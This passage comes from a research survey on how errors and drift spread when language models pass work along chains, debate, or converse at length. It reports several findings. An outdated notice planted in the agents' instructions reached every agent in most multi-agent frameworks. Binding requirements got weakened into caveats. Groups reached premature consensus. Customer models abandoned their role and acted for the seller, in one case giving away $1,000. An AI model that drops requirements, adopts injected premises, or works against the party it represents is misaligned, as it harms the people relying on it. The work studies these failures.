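The multiplication seems to be at fault. It would be valid only if the second check were as likely to catch an error that the first had missed as any other error. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later two caught only about five of the roughly 85 errors that the first had missed. Most of the errors that the second check flagged were ones that the first had already flagged but the next agent had not removed.

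About 23.1% of the errors therefore passed all three checks, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Fewer remained in the final text, probably because agents dropped some of the undetected figures, as they did in the pipeline without checks. The escape rates don't describe an ordinary chain without checks, where 60.7% of the errors survived. They are more useful for deciding where to place checks, which a later section covers.

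### Rewriting the same text many times

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. At each step, the model received only the previous text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. In the main experiment, the same model wrote every text in a chain.

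The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for values towards which the texts drifted, which they call attractors. They fitted a line to the results:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value.

The attractor lies at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose the property is text length, I is 800 characters and s is 0.2, so the attractor is 1,000 characters. A text of 3,000 characters would shrink to 1,400 after 50 steps and 1,080 after 100. A text of 200 characters would grow to 840 and then 968 over the same intervals.

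Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The attractors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. Instruction tuning moved some attractors, so a model's training partly determines where its chain ends up. But none of the four measures captures whether a text is still true.

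In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured factual accuracy directly. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check how many of the claims in the resulting text were supported by the original. In one chain through Thai, a news story began with a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a car. By the tenth round, the fine had gone to a bus, and by the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation after an explosion.

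Translations through French lost facts much more slowly than translations through Thai. For news articles translated through French, the average slope of the factual score was −0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.007 for Mistral-7B, where a slope of zero means no loss. For Thai, the slopes were −0.018 and −0.038.

The researchers then mixed the two models by choosing one at random for each translation. The mixed chain's slope was −0.007 with French and −0.035 with Thai, so in both languages it did about as badly as Mistral alone. Without access to the original, a better model can't restore a fact that a weaker one has lost. However, the standard errors are about half the size of the slopes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

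Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, had mixed effects. In translation chains through French and Thai, the factual score after ten rounds was 0.075 with Gemma and 0.063 without it, and both chains ended at 0.04. In a smaller test, where models rephrased 30 news articles in English, factual accuracy fell faster in the mixed chains than in any chain with a single model, and the mixture with Gemma did worst. Few other experiments isolate the effect of mixing models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of relays between AI systems, leaves comparisons between model families and training regimes to future work.

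Long chains don't always lose so much. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on briefs of twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and told them to reproduce everything. After six steps, a strong commercial model still conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and argues that such a large drop requires a weak model or a task that transforms the content.

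A model that copies accurately also copies mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name after the third step, the wrong name was still there at the sixth step in 83 to 100% of Qwen's chains, depending on the format. The replacement did not detectably affect the other facts. No model could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief revealed the right one. Zeng did not repeat this test with the strong model.

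A chain can also change how strong a claim is without changing its subject. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that an agent has to meet before it may act. Even when the first agent correctly identified such a requirement, it repeatedly became a caveat in summaries and plans, and the next agent could set it aside. The requirement remained binding in every case where the next agent received a direct record of it.

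Settings that preserve facts may still distort how certain they sound. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts survived better at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. But in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models distorted the stated certainty of claims 9 to 20% more when they always chose the most probable token.

### What changes when later models can see the original

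Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested whether the loss comes from changing agents, shortening the record or summarising a summary. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents each played one round and wrote the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, based on that round and the note they had inherited. Consecutive rounds had different layouts, so a note was useful only if it described the general rules.

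All six models tested did worse in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain did only as well as the single agent had after about four, and it lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of past experience. Length alone can't explain the loss, since the designers could state each game's rules in 300 characters.

When each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let each writer consult the full record. In the games where performance had dropped most, this recovered 70 to 82% of the loss. The share of the rules included in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list of what they had confirmed made little difference.

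These results also help explain why Zeng's strong model lost so little. It had to copy facts that someone had already stated, while Liu's agents had to work out rules from several rounds. If an early note contains only a guess, the next writer can't return to the earlier rounds to see what the first one missed. A more capable model may not solve this, because Liu's models lost most on games that were difficult but learnable for them, and better models had the same problem on harder games.

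*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a theory in which chains get worse unless new evidence enters. In Liu's experiment, the chain fell behind even though every round brought new evidence, so the evidence also has to reach later models in a usable form.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Later model's task | What it receives | Origin of the errors |
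|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Revise an answer | Question and all earlier replies | The models' own mistakes |
| *The Hallucination Snowball* | Calculate, narrate, review | Previous reply | Figures that software changed |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translate or rephrase | Previous version | The models' own mistakes |
| Zeng | Reproduce every fact | Previous message | The models' own mistakes and one changed name |
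| Liu | Play a round and write a note | Previous note | The models' own wrong or missing conclusions |

A model that revises an answer has a reason to look for mistakes, while one that calculates a growth rate from a given figure can do its job correctly even if the figure is wrong, as B did with the bridge. Perez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the task matters, because they changed only the instructions and kept the models and texts the same. However, they compared different kinds of rewriting, not revision with calculation.

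The origin of an error affects whether a later model can recognise it. Jamshidi and colleagues chose subjects that were probably in all three models' training data, so DeepSeek-V3 might recognise GPT-5.3's error about photosynthesis. Training helps much less with seeded errors such as an altered figure from one company's accounts, and not at all with an invented person's name. But natural errors carry a risk that seeded ones don't, because a later model may share the weakness that caused them. No model is particularly likely to accept a randomly altered number.

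Access to the original question probably helped Jamshidi and colleagues' models stay on topic, but it gave them no evidence about the right answer. Liu's full record did provide such evidence, so that experiment more strongly supports letting later models consult the sources. Nobody has yet run the financial pipeline with the same agents and access to the filings throughout, so it is unclear how much of the damage there came from the tasks and how much from the missing documents.

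Whether errors appear to grow or shrink can also depend on how they are measured. Suppose A's history of the bridge makes five claims, one of which is the wrong date. B writes a longer account with twenty claims, including the wrong date and the 53-year figure derived from it. The share of wrong claims falls from 20% to 10%, an amplification factor of 0.5, while the number of wrong claims doubles. Jamshidi and colleagues average their score over claims and don't report how many claims each reply contained, so the error score could have fallen along their chains while the number of errors rose.

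## How does one error come to be shared by every model in a group?

In a chain, an error passes through each model once. In a group whose members keep reading each other, it can also return to the model that made it, as the wrong date did when A cited C's account of the bridge. Such an error spreads if the models adopt it from one another faster than they drop it. Xie and colleagues modeled this spread mathematically and then planted an outdated notice in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, the notice reached every agent.

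### Equations borrowed from epidemics

The equations follow a single false claim through a group. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that model i adopts the claim in round t, either by asserting it or by relying on it. The average of these probabilities over all the models is the group's mean adoption. Two rates control how it changes:

- The transmission rate β is the probability that a model takes up the claim after reading one message that contains it.
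- The recovery rate δ is the probability that a model drops the claim from one round to the next, whether through self-correction, an outside check or simply forgetting it.

If model j has adopted the claim with probability sⱼ, its message fails to convince model i with probability 1 − βsⱼ. The paper treats every message as an independent attempt, so the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

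fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t)),

where the product runs over all the models that i reads. With β = 0.4, one mistaken neighbour convinces a model 40% of the time, two do so 64% of the time and three 78%. Adoption in the next round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

The first term covers models that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers models that have just taken it up.

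While adoption is still rare, 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the chance that two messages succeed at once is negligible. The rule then simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where s lists the adoption probabilities, I is the identity matrix and A is a table with a 1 wherever one model reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by the same table round after round soon makes the whole list grow or shrink by a constant factor, 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The error therefore grows at first if

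βρ > δ.

The eigenvalue measures how strongly the network feeds a claim back to its members. It is 1 for two models in dialogue, 2 for a manager that exchanges messages with four workers, and 4 for five models that all read each other. If models drop a claim 10% of the time, it spreads in the dialogue when β exceeds 0.1 and among the five models when β exceeds 0.025. A less convincing error can therefore spread when more models read each other.

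### A dialogue with one mistaken model

If two models have β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 and only the first is mistaken at the start, then after one round the first still holds the error with probability 0.9 and the second has adopted it with probability 0.4. After two rounds, these probabilities are 0.83 and 0.58. The mean probability of holding the error therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and then to 0.70.

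It stops rising when the models drop the claim as fast as they take it up. For two models with equal adoption s, that happens when δs = (1 − s)βs, so

s = 1 − δ/β = 0.75.

The starting point doesn't affect this level. Even if each model's adoption began at 0.01, it would eventually reach 0.75 under these equations.

However, an average can hide what happens in individual dialogues. If both models drop the claim in the same round, neither can pick it up from the other again. A calculation that tracks the pair's four possible states, using the same rates, shows that the error has permanently disappeared in 28% of dialogues after ten rounds. Mean adoption is then 0.61, compared with almost 0.75 from the equations. Xie and colleagues describe their rule as an approximation of expected adoption. It is least accurate for two models, because a larger group is much less likely to drop a claim all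 at once.

### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far a claim spreads in real software, using six frameworks with three or four agents each. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's migration in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They did not count an agent as adopting the notice if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

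The notice reached all agents in MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL. In LangChain, which passes work along a chain, it reached an average of 89.2% of agents. Adoption rose step by step in the chains, while in the frameworks with a central manager it jumped once the manager adopted the notice. Several groups included a reviewer or a quality tester, but these roles didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

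The test made the error hard to catch. Developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had little basis for rejecting the notice, and a reviewer without access to the data source had nothing to check it against. All the agents adopted the false premise, which shows that one can spread to a whole group through ordinary teamwork. But the test provides little evidence about errors that one model makes in an ordinary reply and another has enough information to recognise. The paper also doesn't name the language model behind the agents.

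In the two frameworks with a manager, adoption depended heavily on which agent received the notice first. When the manager received it, adoption reached 100% in both. When a worker received it instead, adoption was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If these figures are shares of agents, one adopter out of four would already be 25%, so the worker often failed to adopt the notice it was given or never got a turn.

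The equations predict a difference in this direction, but a much smaller one. If every message had the same β, a claim planted with the manager of three workers would have an early advantage of √3, or about 1.7, over one planted with a worker. The measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. A likely reason is that workers treat a manager's message as an instruction, while the manager treats a worker's message as a report it can ignore.

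Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections take more effort because other work already depends on the error. In MetaGPT's staged workflow, corrections at the second, fourth and sixth steps came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But this measure counts contaminated work done before the correction, so it would rise with time even if late corrections worked perfectly. It shows that late corrections have more errors to fix, but not whether the agents resist them.

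### How well the equations fit

For the fitted rates, the researchers used a different kind of message. They gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted an agent as adopting it if its output contained the exact string. They ran each network 20 times for five rounds:

| Network of five agents | β | δ | Largest eigenvalue | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.00 |
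| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links | 0.82 |
| All read all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.98 |

The fitted curves stay close to the observed ones. However, each fit adjusts two rates to match only four averages, and it starts all the agents at the same level of adoption instead of starting with one carrier. The table also measures only how reliably agents copy a string. A codeword isn't true or false, so agents have no reason to correct it, and recovery rates near zero are expected. In the paper's baseline runs, which lacked its protective layer, the fitted recovery rates were higher, at 0.08 with a manager and 0.10 where all agents read each other. The corresponding transmission rates were 0.42 and 0.26, so the values in the two-model example are plausible.

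The growth condition doesn't account for how an error spreads along a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so the largest eigenvalue is zero, βρ is zero, and the condition predicts that the codeword will die out. The codeword still reached 92% adoption. The eigenvalue shows only whether an error can sustain itself by circulating, which it doesn't need to do to spread through a short chain. With β = 0.92, a message survives four handoffs 72% of the time in a single pass. The researchers call the condition a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

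### When the two models are unlike

Xie and colleagues use one β and one δ for the whole group. Two differently trained models would probably have different rates, and the same reasoning extends to them, although this step goes beyond the paper and is arithmetic, not an experimental finding. Let β₁₂ be the probability that model 1 takes up a claim from model 2, and β₂₁ the probability of the reverse. While adoption is rare,

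s₁(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ₁)s₁(t) + β₁₂s₂(t)

s₂(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ₂)s₂(t) + β₂₁s₁(t).

A model that drops a claim with probability δ₁ per round keeps it for 1/δ₁ rounds on average. During that time, model 1 passes it to model 2 about β₂₁/δ₁ times, and each of those adoptions leads to β₁₂/δ₂ new ones in model 1. One full trip around the loop therefore multiplies the error by β₁₂β₂₁/(δ₁δ₂), and the error grows only if

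β₁₂β₂₁ > δ₁δ₂.

One sceptical model in a pair can be enough to stop an error from persisting, because the transmission rates are multiplied. Suppose both models drop a claim 30% of the time, so the product of their drop rates is 0.09. If each adopts 80% of what the other asserts, the product of the transmission rates is 0.64, so the error grows and adoption settles at 0.63. If one of them adopts only 10%, the product is 0.08, just below 0.09, and the error eventually dies out.

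The error can still do damage in the meantime. If the credulous model starts with the error, mean adoption falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and then 0.32. If the sceptical model starts with it, the credulous one quickly adopts it, and mean adoption rises to 0.75 before falling to 0.59 and 0.50. In the second case, a team that stops after one round would end up worse than it began. A low β is also not evidence of good judgement, since a model that rejects nearly everything also rejects corrections.

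The equations leave out corrections. In them, a mistaken model drops the claim at the same rate whether its partner is right or just as mistaken, and a right answer never spreads. But Hao and colleagues found that mistaken copies of GPT-4o corrected themselves far more often when most of their peers were right. A fixed δ can summarise this behaviour over one experiment, but it won't carry over to a group with a different share of right answers.

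Shared training also undermines the equations' assumption that an error starts in one place and travels through messages. In the earlier pair of models with an error correlation of 0.5, B is wrong on 60% of the yes-or-no questions that A gets wrong, before it has read any messages. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, mean adoption on those questions would start at 0.80 and drift down towards 0.75. The error would be nearly as common at the end as at the start, even though the conversation had not spread it. Models with similar training may also find the same falsehoods plausible, which would both raise β and lower δ.

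### What went wrong in 3,211 debates

Records of ordinary debates show which errors usually spread, not just which can spread when someone plants them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, which included medical, financial and ethical questions and programming problems. Each team had three, five or seven members, drawn from open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most teams, the members debated for up to five rounds and saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong result, 3,211 had lasted more than one round.

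The researchers had GPT-5.4-nano describe what went wrong in each of these failures and sorted the descriptions into categories. One debate could have several labels. In a check on 200 debates, 93% of the errors that people described in their own words fitted one of the detailed labels.

Two labels dominate. "Premature consensus" means that the models converge without independently checking the answer. "Persistent wrong framing" means that they keep a mistaken reading of the problem after a correction or a better reading has appeared. The researchers compared failures on the six datasets without programming tasks with 500 successful debates from the same datasets:

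| Label | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 94% | 37% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error in using tools or evidence | 38% | 39% |

If programming tasks are included, premature consensus appears in 60% of the failures and persistent wrong framing in 62%. Of the successful debates, 91% also contained at least one error, and Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups recover from their mistakes.

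The gaps are probably smaller than they look. The labelling model was told that something had gone wrong in the failed debates and had to identify it, whereas it had to look for any errors in the successful ones without being told the outcome. A model told that a group ended up wrong will more readily label the group's agreement premature. A wrong framing that persists to the end also almost guarantees a wrong answer.

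The same paper contains a fairer comparison, which it uses to build an early-warning model. GPT-6 Luna labelled 152 pairs of debates without knowing the outcomes. Both debates in a pair dealt with the same question, but only one ended correctly. Luna found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes. The definitions differed slightly, and two labelling runs agreed on only 81% of debates, but this suggests that groups often agree too early on right answers as well. Hasty agreement may spread whichever answer is ahead, so the outcome may depend mostly on whether that answer is right.

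### The turn at round two

Errors of reasoning and framing are most common in the first round, when each model works alone. The number of new errors peaks in round two, just after the models read each other's answers. Errors of agreement increase at that point, and in later rounds a growing share of errors are failures to recover.

Part of this order follows from the definitions. Models can't agree too early with an answer they haven't seen, and they can't fail to repair an error that hasn't happened yet. Fewer debates also reach the later rounds, so fewer errors can occur there. Still, the peak shows that much of the trouble begins when models exchange answers, which is also when Shu's seven judges became almost unanimous.

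Agreement before models talk to each other is a better sign that their answer is correct than agreement afterward. When all members of a group gave the same answer in the first round, they were right 82% of the time, but groups that debated longer were right only 46% of the time. The extra rounds may not have caused the difference, since models agree sooner on easy questions. Still, someone who sees only a unanimous final answer can't tell whether the models agreed from the start or only after debate.

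Stated confidence doesn't help much either. On a scale of 100, it rose by an average of 5.5 points, to 93, in debates that ended correctly and by 10.5 points, to 89, in those that ended wrongly. As more models adopt a wrong answer, they also state it with more confidence in each new message, which could raise β in the spreading equations as the debate goes on.

### Which errors follow which

Pitre and colleagues then examined the order of errors in the failed debates. They measured how often one error followed another and divided this by how often it appeared after the same round in debates without the earlier error. They call this ratio lift, and a lift of 1 means the earlier error makes no difference.

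| Earlier error | Later error | How often it followed | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Ignored tool result | 11.6% | 2.79 |
| Premature consensus | Unchallenged evidence | 5.4% | 1.87 |
| Premature consensus | Ignored correction | 16.5% | 1.62 |
| Ignored tool result | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 1.37 |
| Ignored correction | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 1.22 |

An event can have a high lift and still be rare. After premature consensus, models ignored a tool result in about 12% of debates, compared with about 4% otherwise. Premature consensus followed an ignored tool result 71% of the time, but it would have appeared in about 52% of comparable debates anyway.

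The two directions fit a loop where agreement makes models more likely to neglect contrary evidence, and that neglect makes agreement easier. They fit a common cause equally well, since a hard question or a weak model could produce both errors in either order. The researchers say that their data don't establish causes. The two most common labels, premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, often appear in the same debate. But their lift was close to 1, meaning that neither was much more likely to follow the other than to occur anyway.

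Misread questions and unsupported assumptions often disappeared before the final round, but wrong framings, unresolved disagreements and premature agreement mostly remained. A model can point out that another has misread the question, but no model is left to object to a framing they all share.

### What happens to the majority and to a lone right answer

Across all the debates on the six datasets, 34% of the groups without a correct majority in the first round ended with the right answer, and 91% of the groups that started with a correct majority kept it. Because most groups started without one, the share of right answers rose from 39% before the exchange to 56% after it.

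These results are much better than those of the debates described earlier, but some of the rise comes from missing answers. On the medical questions, only 7% of groups had a correct majority at first, well below what guessing would give, and 63% ended up right. About half of those debates contained at least one reply without a usable answer. On the ethical questions, where the models were asked for a simple verdict, the share of groups that were right fell from 71% to 62%.

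Larger groups were harder on a correct minority. Pitre and colleagues counted the debates in which a few members had the right answer at first and the group either came round to it or overrode it:

| Group size | Came round to the minority | Overrode the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

The minority therefore prevailed in 41% of these cases in groups of three and in 12% in groups of seven. The spreading equations may explain the difference, because if each mistaken message has a 20% chance of convincing a model that is right, two messages have a 36% chance and six have a 74% chance. The larger groups also contained different models, so their size may not be the only reason. Overall, going from three to seven members did not significantly reduce failures. Giving the models access to relevant documents made the largest difference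 of any change.

The paper's main text reports that teams of copies had more failures to recover and fewer communication errors than mixed teams, and suggests that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots. However, the two kinds of team answered different questions, and the researchers decline to compare them in an appendix. The suggested explanation fits what other studies have found about correlated errors, but these debates don't test it.

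### Two models with half a puzzle each

Errors spread for different reasons when each model has only part of the information and must rely on the other's report. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and timetables. They split each puzzle in half between two models, which exchanged messages until one declared an answer or they reached 50 exchanges. For comparison, they gave a single model the whole puzzle.

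The test covered eleven models, including GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, two copies of a model scored 28% lower than the same model alone. The weakest models lost about half their score and the strongest much less. Most of the loss came from the conversation rather than from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions, since a single model that received both halves in the form the pair would have seen kept 93 to 99% of its score.

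Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four steps that the models left out:

1. **Grounding:** every claim should come from something that one of the models can actually see.
2. **Querying:** a model that lacks a fact should ask its partner for it.
3. **Integration:** before proposing an answer, the models should write down what both halves imply together.
4. **Re-derivation:** the model that receives a proposed answer should work it out again before accepting it.

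In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route across a street map on which only the second copy could see the walls. That copy shared a combined map but swapped rows and columns, so it listed walls where its own map had none. The first copy corrected some coordinates but not the walls, which it couldn't see. The two then checked the route step by step against the nonexistent walls and agreed on it. As with the 53 years in the bridge example, they reasoned carefully from a wrong premise.

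A model judge checked every dialogue between copies for the four steps. At least two steps were missing in 67% of the failed dialogues and all four were missing in 22%, although 13% of the failed dialogues contained every step. Missing integration and missing re-derivation usually occurred together, probably because a partner can hardly recalculate an answer when its basis isn't written down. Four human experts agreed well on whether models had asked questions or combined their information, but less well on whether every claim had a source.

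Weak models might both skip steps and fail for other reasons, so the researchers also changed the instructions. Telling the models to carry out all four steps recovered 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. Leaving out the instruction to recalculate and keeping the other three recovered only 10%, which could be due to chance. This is better evidence of cause than the sequences in Pitre and colleagues' debates, and it points to the receiving model's tendency to accept an answer unchecked, which β measures. The size of the gain is uncertain because the main results give an average improvement of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an appendix gives 0.037 for what appears to be the same comparison.

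Sun and colleagues tried only three pairs of different models, all with GPT-4.1 nano as the weaker partner:

| Stronger partner | Two copies of the stronger model | Mixed pair | Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.35 |

The ranges cover both speaking orders. The column headings follow the paper's main text, although its appendix defines the same quantities as the scores of models working alone. In each case the mixed pair scored below the stronger model but closer to it than to the weaker one, much like most mixed teams in debates.

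We would expect a score near the stronger partner's if a single careful reader can interrupt the loop between two models. But the experiment didn't track individual errors, so the stronger model may simply have done most of the solving. On the spatial and relational puzzles, partners in mixed pairs also asked each other for specific facts more often than copies did. The researchers suggest that the difference between the partners prompts questions that copies don't ask. But GPT-4.1 nano was in every pair, so the gap in ability could explain this just as well as a difference in training.

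## What happens when models talk to each other for a very long time?

In long conversations, models tend to drift from their instructions and towards each other's style, and they seldom challenge each other while this happens. Few of the closely studied exchanges lasted more than 50 turns, and the clearest evidence of a shared end state comes from conversations between copies of one model.

### What changes with length

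The standing instructions stay the same length while the transcript grows. If the instructions take up c tokens and each reply adds r tokens, the instructions' share of the context after n replies is

c / (c + nr).

If the instructions take up 500 tokens and each reply adds 200, the instructions make up 20% of the context after 10 replies and 2.4% after 100. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than their length suggests, so they may still affect replies even when their share is small. But the models wrote nearly all the rest of the context, and that text increasingly shapes which replies are likely.

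A transcript can also become too long for a model's context window. The software then has to drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. This can remove a correction even though later replies still repeat the claim it corrected. If B had given the correct date for the bridge, 1887, but the models had kept using 1878, a summary of their first fifty turns might include only 1878.

Small habits can build up in the same way. If each reply contains 10% more effusive words than the one before, the number roughly doubles after 7 replies and is about 17 times as high after 30. A person would probably change the subject long before that. Two models are probably less likely to do so when each receives the other's messages as if they came from a user, especially if their training has made them agreeable.

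### Customers that start to sound like sellers

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues measured how often a model abandons its assigned role and mirrors the model it is talking to (*Echoing*, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026). In most of the experiment, one model played a customer who had to book a hotel room, buy a car or order supplies, and another played the seller. Each had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. One hotel customer had a budget of $150 a night and earned a point for every dollar it saved.

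The 22 customer set-ups used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with different levels of reasoning effort counted separately. The sellers were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting 66 pairings, most of them between different models, produced more than 2,500 conversations.

How often a customer echoed the seller depended on the customer's model. Across the three sales settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed the seller in 64 to 73% of conversations, GPT-4.1 in 5 to 13%, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when ordering supplies to 58% when buying a car. Two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, echoed the seller 11.5% and 9.1% of the time, so less capable models aren't necessarily more likely to do it. The researchers suspect that training data and later tuning explain much of the difference.

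Reasoning made little difference. The average rate was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others, and it was the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Telling hotel customers that they were not responsible for the hotel's revenue didn't solve the problem either, although a reply format covered in a later section worked better.

It is less clear whether the partner's identity mattered. The main results combine the three sellers, so they don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to echo GPT-4o than Gemini. Pairings with and without GPT-4o showed similar patterns, which suggests that the customer's model mattered more than the seller's. Customers also echoed more often than sellers, perhaps because developers train chat models to serve customers rather than to play the customer's role.

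In one car sale, GPT-4o offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. GPT-4o accepted this total, which was $1,000 below its own quote, and never pointed out the contradiction. In another conversation, GPT-4o played a supplier that had no details for the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer, o3, then wrote a formal offer to supply the cells itself, with a price and a delivery date.

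The usual measure of success, a completed transaction, doesn't reveal such mistakes. About 93% of the conversations met it, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which the researchers attribute partly to the growing length of the conversation. But the conversations averaged only about nine turns, so turn 7 or 8 is also when the two sides settle the deal. Confirming a booking is normally the hotel's job, so a customer model that tries to do it will sound like the hotel. An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of the deal's stage by adding several turns of small talk before the first offer. If length is the cause, echoing should then begin earlier in the negotiation.

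The exact rates also depend on which labeller is used. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with its labels 91% of the time. But when four models labelled another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of the conversations, while the other three found it in 38 to 46%.

In a fourth setting, the models played a doctor and a patient. Most showed no echoing, but Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30% of consultations, although it had done well as a customer. So a model that keeps to its role in one kind of conversation can lose it in another.

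### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Models can drift even when they have no assigned role to abandon. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, with profuse thanks, spiritual language, emoji and nearly wordless messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

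The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 such conversations, about 96 times per conversation on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only 33 of them, about 3,000 times in total, and 2,725 of those were in a single conversation. Once a transcript is full of one symbol, the most likely continuation is more of the same symbol.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The strange endings may therefore come partly from software that keeps prompting the models for replies after the conversation has reached a natural close.

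Having a task didn't always prevent this drift. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, the model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One interaction began with the model planning a criminal network and ended in short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse, so drift can evidently lead a model away from a harmful task as well as a useful one.

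Anthropic did not measure errors or contradictions. In the published excerpts, neither copy disputes anything, and each praises and extends what the other wrote. The word "perfect" appeared in every conversation, about 45 times on average. The subject may partly explain the lack of disagreement, because claims about a model's inner life are hard to check and neither copy had facts to correct the other with. These conversations therefore can't show how the copies would have responded to a factual error, such as a wrong date.

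The end state also changes from one Claude model to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each model:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
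| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |

The 35% for Opus 4 and the earlier 90 to 100% probably measure different things. A conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic, and the later tests used different opening instructions. The table does show that models from one company can settle on different subjects, so the end state seems to depend on details of their training.

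### Where might a mixed pair end up?

All these conversations paired a model with a copy of itself, so we can't tell from them where a conversation between Claude and another company's model would end up. Perez and colleagues found that different models pull rewritten text towards different lengths and tones. With simple arithmetic, we can roughly estimate what might happen if two such models took turns rewriting a text.

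Suppose replies can score from 0 to 100 for effusiveness. Model A writes replies that move halfway from the previous score towards 100, while model B's replies move a tenth of the way towards 0. Once the conversation has settled, let x be the score of B's replies. A's next reply then scores x + 0.5(100 − x), or 50 + 0.5x, and B's reply to that scores nine tenths as much:

x = 0.9 × (50 + 0.5x), so x ≈ 82.

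A's replies score about 91. At each turn, A moves the score a larger share of the way to its preferred level than B does, so the pair ends up much closer to A's level than to B's. A would reach 100 with a copy of itself, so a calmer partner helps only a little. If B also moved the score halfway to its own preferred level, its replies would settle at 33 and A's at 67.

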